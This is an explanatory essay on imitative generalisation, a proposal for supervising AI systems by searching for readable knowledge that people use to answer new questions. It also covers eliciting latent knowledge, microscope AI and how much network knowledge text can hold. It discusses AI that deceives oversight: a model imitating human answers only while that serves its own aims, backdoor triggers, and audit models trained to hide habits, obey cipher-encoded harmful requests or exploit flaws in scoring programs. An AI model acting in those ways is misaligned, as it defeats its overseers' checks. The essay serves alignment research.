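# Imitative generalisation and the problem of representing what a neural network knows so that people can understand it

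## What is imitative generalisation, and why does it need knowledge that people can read?

Imitative generalisation is a proposed way of supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems that have learnt more about a subject than the people who check their work. A computer searches for a body of knowledge, called z, that people can read and that helps them predict a large collection of data. People then use z to answer new questions, and a model learns to imitate their answers. Paul Christiano proposed the scheme in 2020 under the name "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who worked on it with Christiano at the AI company OpenAI, gave it its present name in a simplified account, *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). Barnes describes it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, because serious questions remain open. The central question is what sort of object z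 should be.

### Networks and the data they learn from

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a dog breed. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how each operation combines the results of earlier ones. Training usually uses gradient descent, in which a program calculates what small change to each weight would reduce the network's error on a set of examples, makes those changes, and repeats. After training, the weights stay fixed. When the network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which vary with the input. What the network learns from its examples is stored in the weights and affects the activations, but neither is labelled with what it represents. Saying that a network "knows" something means that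 its computations carry and use that information, whether or not it ever appears in an answer.

A network's good performance in training is a reason to trust it on further questions of the same kind, but not much reason to trust it on others. Statisticians call samples independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each is a separate random draw from one pool. If the training examples and the later questions are i.i.d., the error rate on held-back training examples that the network has not seen is a fair guide to the error rate in use. Under distribution shift, where the later questions come from a different pool, it may be no guide at all. Many rules can fit the same examples but give different answers on everything else. The rule a network learns depends on its architecture and the details of training, and researchers call its tendency to learn some rules rather than others its implicit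 prior. Barnes told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that there is no particular reason to believe this prior is a good one.

### The supervision problem

Suppose a firm trains an AI system to trade shares and to answer questions about the world. If the system buys a share because it predicts a merger, the firm would want to know about the merger. Christiano (2021), in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, describes the obvious approach, which is to train the system on questions that people can answer reliably and hope that it also reports what it knows on harder questions. Christiano calls this hoped-for behaviour the intended policy. But a system could also score well by predicting what a person would say. The two policies give the same answers to questions that people can answer and differ on those that people cannot, which are the questions the firm needed help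 with.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes the same point with a fictional vault. An AI system guards a diamond by choosing among plans too complicated for its owners to follow, so the owners judge each plan by the camera footage that the system predicts. Some plans protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it while the camera still shows a diamond. A component trained to answer questions could be a "direct translator", which puts the system's own picture of events into human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. If every training example is simple enough for people to label correctly, both make no errors in training, and it is not obvious which of them gradient descent would find. If people sometimes mislabel an example, the human simulator does better because it reproduces the mistake.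 Christiano also worries that a system whose main task already involves predicting people has most of a human simulator built, while translating from its own terms into human language may need new machinery.

People can supervise a model on questions they cannot answer unaided. They can reward answers that they recognise as good but could not have produced, check an argument with AI help, or run an experiment. Barnes still expects these methods to miss some of what a model has learnt from raw data, because the only evidence for that knowledge is its track record. Barnes gave Filan an example from physics. One expert says that reasoning from the conservation of energy gives the right answer more often on a certain kind of problem, another says that reasoning from forces works better, and neither has an argument beyond the problems they have tried. An overseer (the person, possibly with AI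 help, who must judge a model's answers or plans) could settle the dispute by going through all those problems, but would have to go through them again for the next claim of this type, and a large model may rely on a great many such claims.

How much this matters depends on how much oversight people need. In the interview, Barnes said that access to everything a model knows would be enough to catch a deceptive plan, because people could ask whether the plan had consequences they would object to. Barnes was less sure that this much access is necessary, and hoped it is not.

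### How the scheme works

The labelled examples, D, are questions x with known answers y. The new questions, D′, have no labels and come from a different pool. For instance, D might hold questions about past events and D′ questions about the coming decade. Ordinary machine learning would train a network on D and run it on D′, at the risk that what the network learnt doesn't apply to the new questions. If D were small, a person could avoid that risk by reading all of D, learning from it and answering the questions in D′. The person's judgement, rather than the network's tendencies, would then determine how to apply what was learnt from D to D′. When D is far too large to read, imitative generalisation tries to approximate the answers such a person would give, with z standing in for what they would have learnt.

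The procedure that Barnes gives runs roughly as follows.

1. People look at candidate versions of z and judge how plausible each one is, before seeing how well it fits the data. These judgements are the human prior. A model learns to predict them.
2. People look at a question x from D together with a candidate z, and judge how likely each answer is on the assumption that z is true. These judgements are the human likelihood. Another model learns to predict them.
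3. A program searches for the z with the highest total score:

 log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), with the sum running over every pair (x, y) in D.

4. While the search goes on, people judge fresh samples of whatever candidates it has reached, and both models train again on the new judgements.
5. People take the winning z and use it to answer a sample of the questions in D′. A last model learns to imitate those answers, and then answers the rest of D′.

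Without step 4, the search would drift towards candidates unlike any that people had judged, and the two models would have to predict human judgements under the kind of distribution shift that the scheme is meant to avoid. In practice, people would compare two candidates, or two answers, and a model would turn the comparisons into scores, so nobody would have to give a logarithm. A person using z considers one question at a time, and nobody has to take in all of D.

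The advantage is that each network works only on material from the pool it trained on, and people can check a sample of its output at any time. The step from D to D′, which no one can check against known answers, relies on human judgement. Barnes adds the condition that the models must be able to learn to imitate people well, given plenty of examples. Weaker models would answer the new questions partly as people would and partly in their own way.

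Even with capable models, random checks give limited protection. They bound the average quality of the answers, and a model that fails on one question in ten million will probably pass them. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), a long exposition of the idea, adds that i.i.d. sampling is a theoretical construct. Real questions arrive over time, and a model might detect that people have stopped modifying it. A system with aims of its own could imitate human answers for as long as doing so served those aims. Imitative generalisation therefore addresses a narrower problem, in which people lack the knowledge to tell good answers from bad ones.

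### Huskies on snow

In Barnes's worked example, some labellers know what dogs are but cannot name the breeds, and they have no guidebook. They have a set of photographs, D, labelled with the correct breeds, and need to label another set, D′. Every husky in D happens to stand on snow, but some of the huskies in D′ stand on grass. A network that has learnt to answer "husky" whenever the lower half of the picture is mostly white will do perfectly well on D but misname the huskies on grass.

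Here z is a guidebook, and the search compares possible entries for "husky". The figures below are invented. They are natural logarithms of probabilities, so a number closer to zero is better.

| Entry for "husky" in z | Human prior | Fit to D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| A picture with many white pixels in its lower half | −20 | −10 | −30 |

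The two entries let a labeller predict the known breeds equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior. People who know anything about dogs find it odd to define a breed by the colour of the ground. The entry describing a wolf-like dog therefore scores 15 higher, which amounts to odds of more than three million to one. The labellers then use the winning guidebook on D′ and recognise the huskies on grass.

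The advantage of 15 is fixed, but the fit to the data is a sum that grows with every photograph. Suppose many huskies in D are blurred or half hidden, so that a labeller with the wolf-like description gives "husky" a probability of 0.8 on each, while a labeller with the white-pixel rule gives it 0.95. Each photograph then favours the white-pixel rule by about 0.17. If nothing else in D counts against that rule, 88 such photographs are enough to outweigh the prior, and the search returns the rule that fails on grass. This is correct Bayesian reasoning, because snow is evidence of a husky within D.

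A richer z could solve this problem. One candidate might describe the husky as a wolf-like dog and add that nearly all the huskies in D appear on snow. This description could fit D as well as the white-pixel rule does, at −10, and if people gave it a prior of −8, its total of −18 would be higher than those of the other two candidates. Labellers who read it would know to ignore the snow in pictures from elsewhere. But this only works if the search finds such a description and the labellers can read it.

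Barnes points out that nobody would use this scheme to label dogs, because the labellers could use an existing guide or study D and make their own notes. The scheme is worth the effort only where no guide exists and the pattern in the data is too complicated for people to find from a few examples.

### The match with Bayesian updating

The score in step 3 is Bayes's rule in logarithms. For someone who starts with a prior over possible versions of z and then sees all of D, the rule gives

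P(z | D) = P(z) × Π P(y | x, z) / P(D).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The term log P(D) is the same for every z, so it does not affect which z scores highest, and the remaining terms make up the score that the search maximises. The derivation assumes that the answers in D are independent of one another given z, so people can judge each example separately. The highest-scoring z is then the one that an ideally consistent person would find most probable after reading all the data.

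Christiano and Barnes intend z to be a distribution of belief rather than a single best guess, so that it might give 70 per cent to one account of how a disease spreads and 30 per cent to another. The prior term then becomes minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of z from people's prior beliefs, which penalises z for departing from them. If the fit to each example is the average log probability across the hypotheses in z, the highest-scoring z is exactly the Bayesian posterior. Barnes told Filan that the scheme was never meant to deliver a point estimate. *Notes on Learning the Prior* expresses doubt about this, because every concrete version so far seems to reduce to a single most probable z. That z would leave out a rival account that was only slightly less probable, and the people answering D′ would have no way of knowing there had been any doubt.

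People are also poor at assigning priors, even to simple statements. The alternative is a network's implicit prior, and in principle people could adopt it on any matter where they concluded, after careful thought, that it was better than their own. The practical difficulty would remain. A labeller can judge in a second whether a breed of dog is likely to be defined by white pixels, but judging whether a z with a million interlocking claims is plausible as a whole is a different kind of task.

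### Why prediction alone is not enough

The scoring rule doesn't require z to be readable, so people have to insist on it. Barnes gave Filan the example of a z that just tells people to copy the output of a big neural network. People who follow this instruction label D almost perfectly, but on D′ they are back to trusting a network whose behaviour there nobody can vouch for. The human prior has to penalise this z enough for a more informative one to win. Barnes hopes that whenever people could extract further structure from the network and look at it, a z containing that structure will beat the bare instruction to trust the network. Barnes thought this seemed doable but also found it very confusing, since it depends on a way of writing z that can represent the structure.

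The arithmetic from the husky example applies here too, with worse consequences. If the readable z predicts even slightly worse than the network on a typical example, the shortfall adds up over D, and with enough data it will exceed any fixed penalty in the prior. People could forbid the black box, but their system would then perform worse than the one they refused to use, and somebody less careful might use the black box instead.

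A simpler plan would be to train an oracle, a network that outputs predictions, to explain each one. People would reward it for correct predictions and penalise explanations that looked suspicious. But nothing in this plan requires the explanation to describe the computation behind the prediction. An oracle that relied on snow to identify huskies could label one correctly and cite its pointed ears and thick fur. Given a picture of a husky on grass, it could call the dog a malamute and give an equally fluent explanation about the set of the tail. It would have received the highest reward throughout training, because its predictions on D were right and its explanations sounded sensible.

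Imitative generalisation scores z by how well people can predict when they use it. The facts in D can reach the final answers only through z, so if a guidebook leaves out what distinguishes a husky, labellers get huskies wrong and the guidebook's score falls. The oracle's explanations are not constrained in this way. The constraint does not ensure that every part of z is true, though, because a partly false z might still help people predict well on D.

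### Microscope AI

An older proposal also relies on a readable record of what a network has learnt. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports the idea of "microscope AI" from long conversations with Olah, who then led the OpenAI team that studied the insides of networks. Developers would train a network to predict a dataset but never let it act on its predictions. They would inspect the network to work out what it had learnt about the world, then use those insights to make their own decisions. Hubinger's example is Google Translate. Someone using it as a microscope would examine its weights for the knowledge of languages they contain, rather than use its translations.

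Barnes sees two safety benefits in this. Nobody has to deploy anything that resembles an agent, a system that acts in pursuit of goals. People can also examine each piece of knowledge before they rely on it, so they can catch concepts that generalise badly. A modest version already existed in the OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what each significant neuron and layer in several vision networks responded to. According to Barnes, the team that built it learnt a good deal from browsing it about how to tell dog breeds apart. It is hard to say how much of those networks' knowledge the images conveyed. Olah did not expect microscopes to compete with agents, and put most of his hope in other uses of the same research, such as auditing a network before release.

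Under microscope AI, people train an unreadable network and then extract a readable object from it, while imitative generalisation searches over readable objects from the start and judges each one by how well people predict with it. Both proposals fail if no readable object contains what the network knows. Barnes told Filan that the core difficulty of imitative generalisation ends up close to the hard problems of interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs. The most relevant branch here is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

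Since then the proposals have moved closer together. Christiano at first imagined a z much larger than any network, perhaps a whole library that another model would produce on demand. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes a comment from about a year later in which Christiano had mostly given up this idea and expected z to reflect the structure of the unreadable network. Christiano wrote in 2021 that the scheme would sometimes need neural networks to translate between a model's internal terms and human language, and that this would bring back many of the difficulties of training on questions people can answer. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if z has to resemble the weights, imitative generalisation may turn back into a version of microscope AI. That seems right for how z is represented, though the scoring rule would still work as a way to test interpretations.

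### Three demands on z

Barnes wants z to be able to hold everything that a neural network could learn from the data, to be easy to optimise, and to be understandable to people. Each of these is easy to achieve alone, and an ordinary network achieves the first two together. Its weights hold whatever it has learnt, by definition, and gradient descent finds them efficiently because a computer can calculate the effect of a small change in each weight. But people cannot understand what the network has learnt by reading billions of weights.

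A page of plain instructions, by contrast, is easy for people to understand but too short to hold much knowledge. Lengthening it into a library might make room for the missing knowledge, but a person could no longer read it all, and the search would have no gradient to follow because words can't be changed by very small amounts. The other form that Barnes considers is a network with written labels on its parts. This keeps the easy search over weights, but the labels have to be true of the parts they describe.

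The designers also cannot relax one demand, even slightly, to meet the others. If z holds less than the network knows, the overseer lacks information that the scheme was supposed to supply. If finding z takes far more resources than training the network, the scheme is not competitive. A competitive scheme, in this field, is one that needs few more resources than ordinary training of an unreadable network and performs little worse. Christiano and colleagues care about efficiency partly because gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with fewer resources than anything that resembles human science. They suggest that a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far more resources to train if it also had to explain why a protein folds as it does. Imitative generalisation appeals to them because people would benefit from the efficiency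 of the search by adopting whichever change to their own picture of the world let them predict best. They consider it more speculative than having AI assistants speed up ordinary science.

Readability is the only requirement that distinguishes imitative generalisation from ordinary machine learning. It would also be the easiest to drop, because a z that nobody understood could still produce excellent labels on D. Without it, people cannot use their prior to judge z, and the white-pixel rule carries over to D′ inside a z they cannot read. Dogs are easier to describe readably because people can see their features well and have many words for them, and a diagram can show what a sentence leaves out. Barnes could not see what would provide similar help with instructions about how proteins fold.

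## How much of a network's knowledge can be written down in words?

The simplest form for z is plain text, such as a guidebook to dog breeds or a library about the whole world. Christiano's original proposal uses text because he considers it in some sense universal. This claim relies on AI helpers that can guide a person through a document too long to read alone. If a person with that help can reach sound conclusions by reasoning in language, then language can presumably also express whatever they need to know. Christiano conceded that complex beliefs might take a very long text, perhaps many orders of magnitude longer than the network itself.

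In a trivial sense, text can capture everything a network knows, because someone could print all its weights as decimal numbers, add instructions for the arithmetic, and let a patient reader work out any output by hand. Just reading 7 billion weights at one per second would take 222 years, and it would teach the reader nothing about the subjects the network knows, such as dogs. A useful text has to state the knowledge in the weights in words that people can apply.

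### How long the text would be

Separate facts are the easiest kind of knowledge to count. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented biographies that gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Because no fact could be guessed from another, recording them all takes a known minimum number of bits (yes-or-no choices). They used the accuracy of each model's recall to calculate how many bits it must have stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter (weight) when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times.

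That figure gives a rough length for a text holding all the facts in a fairly small language model:

1. A model with 7 billion parameters, at 2 bits each, stores 14 billion bits.
2. If each English word carries 10 bits, writing them down takes 1.4 billion words.
3. At 250 words a minute, reading them takes 5.6 million minutes, or 10.7 years without a break. Someone who read for 2,000 hours a year would need 47 years.

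The reading speed is about right. Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. The other two inputs are much less certain.

Measurements of how much a network can store per parameter differ by several times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences, which can only be memorized, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for a family of small networks in a similar experiment with random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, suspect that earlier estimates were too low. They tuned small networks far more thoroughly and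 showed them each fact up to 40,000 times. The width a network needed (the length of its lists of activations) then grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But their largest set had just 49,920 facts, and their parameter count leaves out the table that holds a row of numbers for each name, and that table grew with the data. The upper limit on storage is set by the precision of the weights, since a weight stored in 16 bits can't hold more than 16 bits of information.

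Ten bits a word is probably too high, so it understates how long the text would be. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a passage and estimated that each letter of printed English conveys about 1 bit, or five or six bits for an average word. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) got a similar figure in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* using a language model instead of people. The rate may be lower still in long documents. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that text keeps getting easier to predict as a model sees more of what came before, up to about 10,000 characters.

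Many of those bits concern wording rather than facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain 20.5 billion words, and believe that these texts hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If this guess is right, ordinary prose contains less than 0.7 bits of fact per word.

| Assumptions for a model with 7 billion parameters | Words | Years of unbroken reading |
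|---|---|---|
| 2 bits per parameter, 10 bits per word | 1.4 billion | 11 |
| 0.78 bits per parameter, 10 bits per word | 0.55 billion | 4 |
| 3.6 bits per parameter, 10 bits per word | 2.5 billion | 19 |
| 2 bits per parameter, 5 bits per word | 2.8 billion | 21 |
| 2 bits per parameter, written as textbook prose | at least 20.5 billion | at least 156 |

One person could never read texts this long, but their size is modest compared with the network's. At about six characters a word, 1.4 billion words take up about 8 gigabytes, while 7 billion weights at 16 bits each take up 14 gigabytes. Even 20.5 billion words of textbook prose would be less than ten times the size of the network. If the text has to be many orders of magnitude longer, the extra length must come from knowledge that isn't a list of facts.

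### What a count of facts leaves out

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) divides a language model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language itself. The division is conceptual, and Li does not measure how many parameters each group contains. But facts do seem to behave differently from skills. Li tested 93 open models on about 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, and the logarithm of a model's size accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in scores. Newer models did not do measurably better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved a great deal at reasoning. Better training is therefore unlikely to shorten the list of facts much. The largest model in the sample had 1.6 trillion parameters, and reading its facts as text would take about 2,400 years on the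 original assumptions.

The estimate leaves out the length needed to describe skills, but it overstates the length in other ways. Allen-Zhu and Li deliberately made their facts random, whereas real facts are partly predictable from one another. Li's example is a founding year, which almost certainly falls within a span of about 500 years and so takes about 9 bits to specify, compared with 32 for an arbitrary 32-bit number. General rules can also replace long lists of cases, and people already know many of the facts.

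Most of the text would be irrelevant to any one task. A labeller looking at a photograph needs to read only the entries for a few similar breeds, as long as something reliably picks out the right ones. Reading selectively helps more with answering questions than with applying the human prior, because people who judge whether z as a whole is plausible don't know in advance which of its claims a later question will depend on.

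People also read text faster than they absorb it. The schedule above delivers about 42 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people typing, perceiving and remembering process task-relevant information at only about 10 bits a second. At that rate, absorbing 14 billion bits would take 44 years.

### Skills that people learn from examples

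A person can learn to tell a husky from a malamute by looking at a few dozen of each and still be unable to say how they do it. Philosophers call this kind of ability tacit knowledge. A guidebook might say that the malamute is heavier and has a broader head. But "broader" is useful only to someone who already has a sense of how broad a husky's head usually is, and people get that from looking at huskies.

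Barnes expects explaining breeds in words to be much harder than showing examples, and expects that labellers who check for listed features may do worse than people who rely on unconscious pattern recognition. This loss matters because z competes with a network whose patterns don't have to be put into words. Christiano noticed the same gap in forecasting. Someone who reads a few pages of background would probably make worse forecasts than someone who had practised on the data for years, even if the pages contained every lesson the second person could have written down.

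The main difficulty with a written description is applying it, rather than its length. A longer entry on huskies could list the angle of the ears and the distance between the eyes, but the labeller would have to estimate each one from a photograph and then weigh them all together, which is slow and probably less accurate than a trained person's judgment at a glance. People can still pass the knowledge on by showing examples, because the learner's eyes and brain can pick up most of the pattern from them.

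### Where perception gives no help

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label photographs of dogs using only a text. The instruction "Look for pointed ears" would not help this person. The text would have to explain how to go through the picture pixel by pixel and calculate where the edges are, then how edges form an ear, and so on up to the whole dog.

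Rough arithmetic shows how much calculation a labeller avoids by being able to see a picture. A small colour photograph, 224 pixels on each side, has three numbers for every pixel. One simple test for edges multiplies the 27 numbers in each three-by-three patch by fixed weights and adds up the results. Applying it across the picture takes about 1.35 million multiplications. At one per second, a labeller would need nearly 16 days to find the edges that run in a single direction, and recognising an ear would take far more calculation.

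The instructions for that test fit in a paragraph, so a short text can describe a computation that no person could finish. Higher-level features need longer descriptions. Barnes thinks that writing down everything a vision network knows about images would take an extremely long text, because nobody has a short set of rules for recognising a floppy ear from edges. Sighted people don't need such instructions because their visual system has already done this processing before they start to read.

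With proteins, everyone is in the blind labeller's position. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A person reading the letters sees nothing that resembles a shape. A textbook can state the physical forces between atoms, but calculating the shape from them would take far too long by hand. A network that predicts the shape has learned some shortcut, and people may have no words for any of its steps.

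### Knowledge that a model cannot state

A language model could write z, since it already writes fluent prose, but it can hold information that it is unable to put into words. The clearest example is a backdoor, which an attacker implants by adding examples to the training data. The model then behaves normally until a prompt contains a secret phrase, called the trigger, which might make it obey harmful requests. Its weights must contain something that distinguishes the trigger from other phrases. The model may still fail to name the trigger when asked, because the attacker's examples only train it to recognise the phrase, and producing the phrase is a different computation. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses the term "backdoor self-awareness" for a model's ability to state its own trigger correctly when the prompt doesn't contain it.

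The gap extends to ordinary facts. *Inside-Out* (2025) ranked possible answers to factual questions in two ways, one based on a language model's internal computations and the other based only on what it expresses outwardly. Across three models, the internal method revealed an average of 40 per cent more knowledge. These facts can be stated in ordinary words, so a lack of vocabulary can't explain the difference.

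Some training can narrow the gap between what a network has learned and what it can put into words. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made several hundred copies of an open language model and trained a different habit into each, such as playing down fire risks or making mistakes only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make any of these copies describe its own habit when asked. A second round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. They tested whether the adapter also worked on copies with habits that were not used to train it.

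The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that have hidden habits and have learnt not to admit them. An AI investigator using the adapter included the true habit among its ten guesses 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their habit correctly at least once.

The adapter's failures are more informative about z. Nine other models had learnt to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. Their reports often revealed that they would comply with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages during training, never in anything the models had to produce. Another model had learnt dozens of habits that exploit flaws in an automatic scoring program. Its reports revealed 16 of 52 with the adapter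 and 2 without, but never mentioned their shared aim of getting high scores, so an overseer would learn little from them about why the model behaves as it does.

The adapter also produces many false reports. On a model with none of the implanted habits, it tends to describe habits from its own training examples. It also does worse on habits that were in the original model before the adapter was trained. It correctly reported two such habits 8 and 10 per cent of the time, compared with 22 and 26 per cent when the same habits were added later. This is discouraging for imitative generalisation, because z is supposed to hold what a network learnt from all its data, and most of that was already in the original model.

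A far smaller adapter, confined to one layer of a network, achieved 69 per cent of the full version's performance. Shenoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the models could already nearly describe themselves and needed only a little help. That is plausible, but the choice of habits made this result likely. The experimenters produced most of the habits by writing an instruction in English and training a copy of the model on the resulting behaviour, so these habits had short descriptions before they were trained. There may be no short description of what a network has learnt about protein folding from examples alone. The same doubt applies to natural language autoencoders, which are meant to put a network's activations directly into words.

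### Adding pictures, examples and code

The scheme does not require z to be prose. A guidebook could include photographs as well as diagrams, and these would solve much of the difficulty with dogs, because people who look at ten huskies usually notice the features that matter and ignore the snow.

Examples also leave the generalising to the labeller, as the scheme intends. But labellers may not be able to say what they have learnt, so nobody can check it as they could check a sentence. In an unfamiliar field, people may have no sensible expectations about which features matter. Someone who studied a thousand proteins and their shapes might learn nothing, or might pick up an accidental pattern as readily as a network would. Drawings of folded proteins are easy to look at, but they show only the result of folding, not the reason for it.

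People can use more of what a network knows if it is written as code, since a computer can do the arithmetic. The blind labeller could run a program that finds the edges in a second, and a biologist could run a simulation instead of reading about one. This helps wherever a short program can capture what the network knows, such as the orbits of planets or the rules of a tax system. But nobody has written a short program that recognises floppy ears, and the programs that do it well are neural networks. If z includes one of these networks, the blind labeller can work from a report that the ears are floppy, which Barnes considers a large improvement on text alone. The labeller then has to trust that the part of the network labelled "floppy ears" detects only floppy ears.

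## Can readable knowledge be found as cheaply as a network is trained?

Developers can already get good predictions by training an unreadable network, so a readable z is of little use unless finding it is about as efficient. Christiano worried from the start that it would be less efficient. Finding z might be much harder than training a network on the same data, and the search also needs a model that predicts how people would answer given any z it tries. Most of the difficulty lies in the search itself. The model may add little work, because it only has to be accurate for candidates close to the current one.

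### A gradient for every weight

Backpropagation, the calculation behind gradient descent, works backwards through a network from its error to find how a small change in each weight would affect that error. It does this for all the weights at once and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. Without it, a program would have to change each weight slightly and run the network again each time. For 7 billion weights, at 1,000 runs a second, a single step of training would take 81 days.

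A text has no slopes to calculate, because nothing lies halfway between "pointed ears" and "white pixels", and one "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A program can only change some words and check the score. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 25 million ways to change a single word in a 500-word guidebook. To score each version on just 256 photographs, labellers or models of them would have to make 6.4 billion judgements. Most of the changes would turn a sentence into nonsense. The better guidebook might also differ by a whole paragraph, and the number of possible 500-word texts has about 2,350 digits.

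### Ways to guide the search

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes suggests that labellers could write down their own hypotheses about what each breed looks like, and a model could learn to imitate them. The search would then try only descriptions that a person might have written, instead of changing words at random. However, the model would mostly propose what people would have guessed. Christiano also considered having people suggest changes to the current z, which might help because many small changes can lead to a text that nobody would have thought of in one go.

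Christiano wanted to make gradient descent usable again by searching inside the imitating model. Such a model can turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a text. A program can calculate how the score depends on each number, so gradient descent can adjust the code, and with it the text, to improve the score. Christiano hoped, and found it quite plausible, that learning to imitate human exploration would be easy compared with the rest of the training, and that searching through codes would be easier than searching through a network's weights. But gradient descent may push the code far from any that people's own proposals would produce, and the model may then write text that no person would have written.

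When z is a network with written labels on its parts, Barnes suggests starting from an ordinary network trained on D and then adjusting the weights and labels together. That network already has parts that respond to ears and fur, so the search begins close to a good solution and less has to be explained in text. But because the labels are words, they still have no gradient.

*Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks* (2026) describes one way to search over numbers and text together, for networks that solve problems such as planning a delivery route. The method uses a bank of programs, each described in words, and a router, trained by gradient descent, that weights each program's output. The programs all share the same numerical error, which makes it a poor guide for rewriting them. The method therefore picks out the cases that matter most for each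 program, and a language model turns the failures in those cases into written advice and rewrites the code.

Researchers call such advice a "textual gradient". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 method and describes TextGrad, a later system that passes written criticism back through a chain of language-model calls, much as backpropagation passes numbers back through layers. *AGAR* (2026) compares its own system's written guidelines to weights, and a rewrite of them to a gradient step. Lee, in *We Should Take Text Optimization More Seriously*, argues that changing the text around a model has the same function as changing its weights, and objects to the common view that real learning happens only in the weights.

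Lee may be right about the function, but a numerical gradient is more dependable than written criticism. A small enough step along the gradient will reduce the error on the examples used to calculate it. Written criticism is a guess about what went wrong, and nobody knows whether a rewrite has helped until they have tried it, so how much work the search takes depends on how good the guesses are.

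### Why science might not keep up

Instead of searching for z, people could try to gain a network's knowledge by having AI assistants do science for them. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, including reading, argument and experiment. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and work as well as they can. The owners of the diamond vault would then understand many plans that would have fooled them before. Christiano and colleagues still think this approach could fail because it could require too many resources.

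Gradient descent changes a network in whatever way improves its predictions, while people change their picture of the world only in ways they understand. There is no particular reason why the two processes should need the same effort to acquire the same knowledge, and either could need less for a given subject. If gradient descent needs much less for some of what the vault's AI has learnt, an assistant able to teach people all of it might take far more computing power to train than the vault's AI did. A competitive method can use only slightly more.

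When people have improved their understanding as far as their resources allow, the vault's AI still knows something they don't. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a fact about transistors that can be used to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look innocuous. A component that answered questions from people's improved understanding would make no mistake in training that they or their assistants could detect. But if the AI later used the transistor trick, the component would wrongly report that the diamond was safe.

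This is an argument about what could happen. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work however capable AI becomes, so they reject a strategy as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails. They don't estimate how often gradient descent is more efficient than science, or by how much. Examples of science keeping up with gradient descent would not refute their argument, but would matter to anyone deciding how much to worry.

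Christiano and colleagues propose replying by spending the same computing power on imitative generalisation. They grant that the search might work, but object that people may not recognise their own concepts in what it finds. But this reply works only if a search over readable objects can be about as efficient as gradient descent. If it can't, imitative generalisation falls behind for the same reason science does.

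### What better AI researchers change

In 2021 no AI system could carry out a research project alone. In late 2026 AI systems do so in several fields and write clear explanations of what they find, so automated science has become much cheaper. How far this weakens the argument depends on the field. In mathematics the result of research is a proof, which people can read, at least in principle. But an AI researcher with a large set of protein data would probably train a network on it, as human researchers do, and a more capable AI researcher would also train that network sooner. The AI researcher could explain very well how it designed the network and how accurate the predictions were, but everything the network had learnt about folding would stay in the weights, which people can't read.

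Christiano and colleagues imagined a predictor and a separate assistant that developers would have to train to explain things. Today a single language model often does both jobs, so most of the training serves both. What remains is to compare the resources needed to put a lesson into text with those needed to put it into the weights, and researchers have measured these.

They come from prompt optimisation, which improves a language model's performance by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares prompt optimisation with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The paper's optimiser, also called GEPA, works roughly as follows.

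1. It starts with a simple prompt and sets aside some of the training tasks for comparing prompts.
2. It picks a prompt from its pool, favouring those that have the best score on the largest number of these tasks.
3. It runs the model with this prompt on a few other tasks and records the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages.
4. A language model reads the record, works out what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
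5. If the new version does better on the same few tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the tasks it set aside.
6. When the budget is spent, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score.

If the search favours prompts that are best at something, rather than always improving the one with the best average, it does not get stuck on a prompt that no small rewrite can improve.

Across six tasks, GEPA beat a standard form of reinforcement learning by 6 per cent on average and by up to 20 per cent, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts (scored attempts at a task). People can easily read what it learnt. One system answers questions by searching for documents twice. Its original prompt only told the model to write the second query from the question and a summary of the first search. The optimised prompt explained that this query should look for what the first search had missed. For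 example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the second query should name the region.

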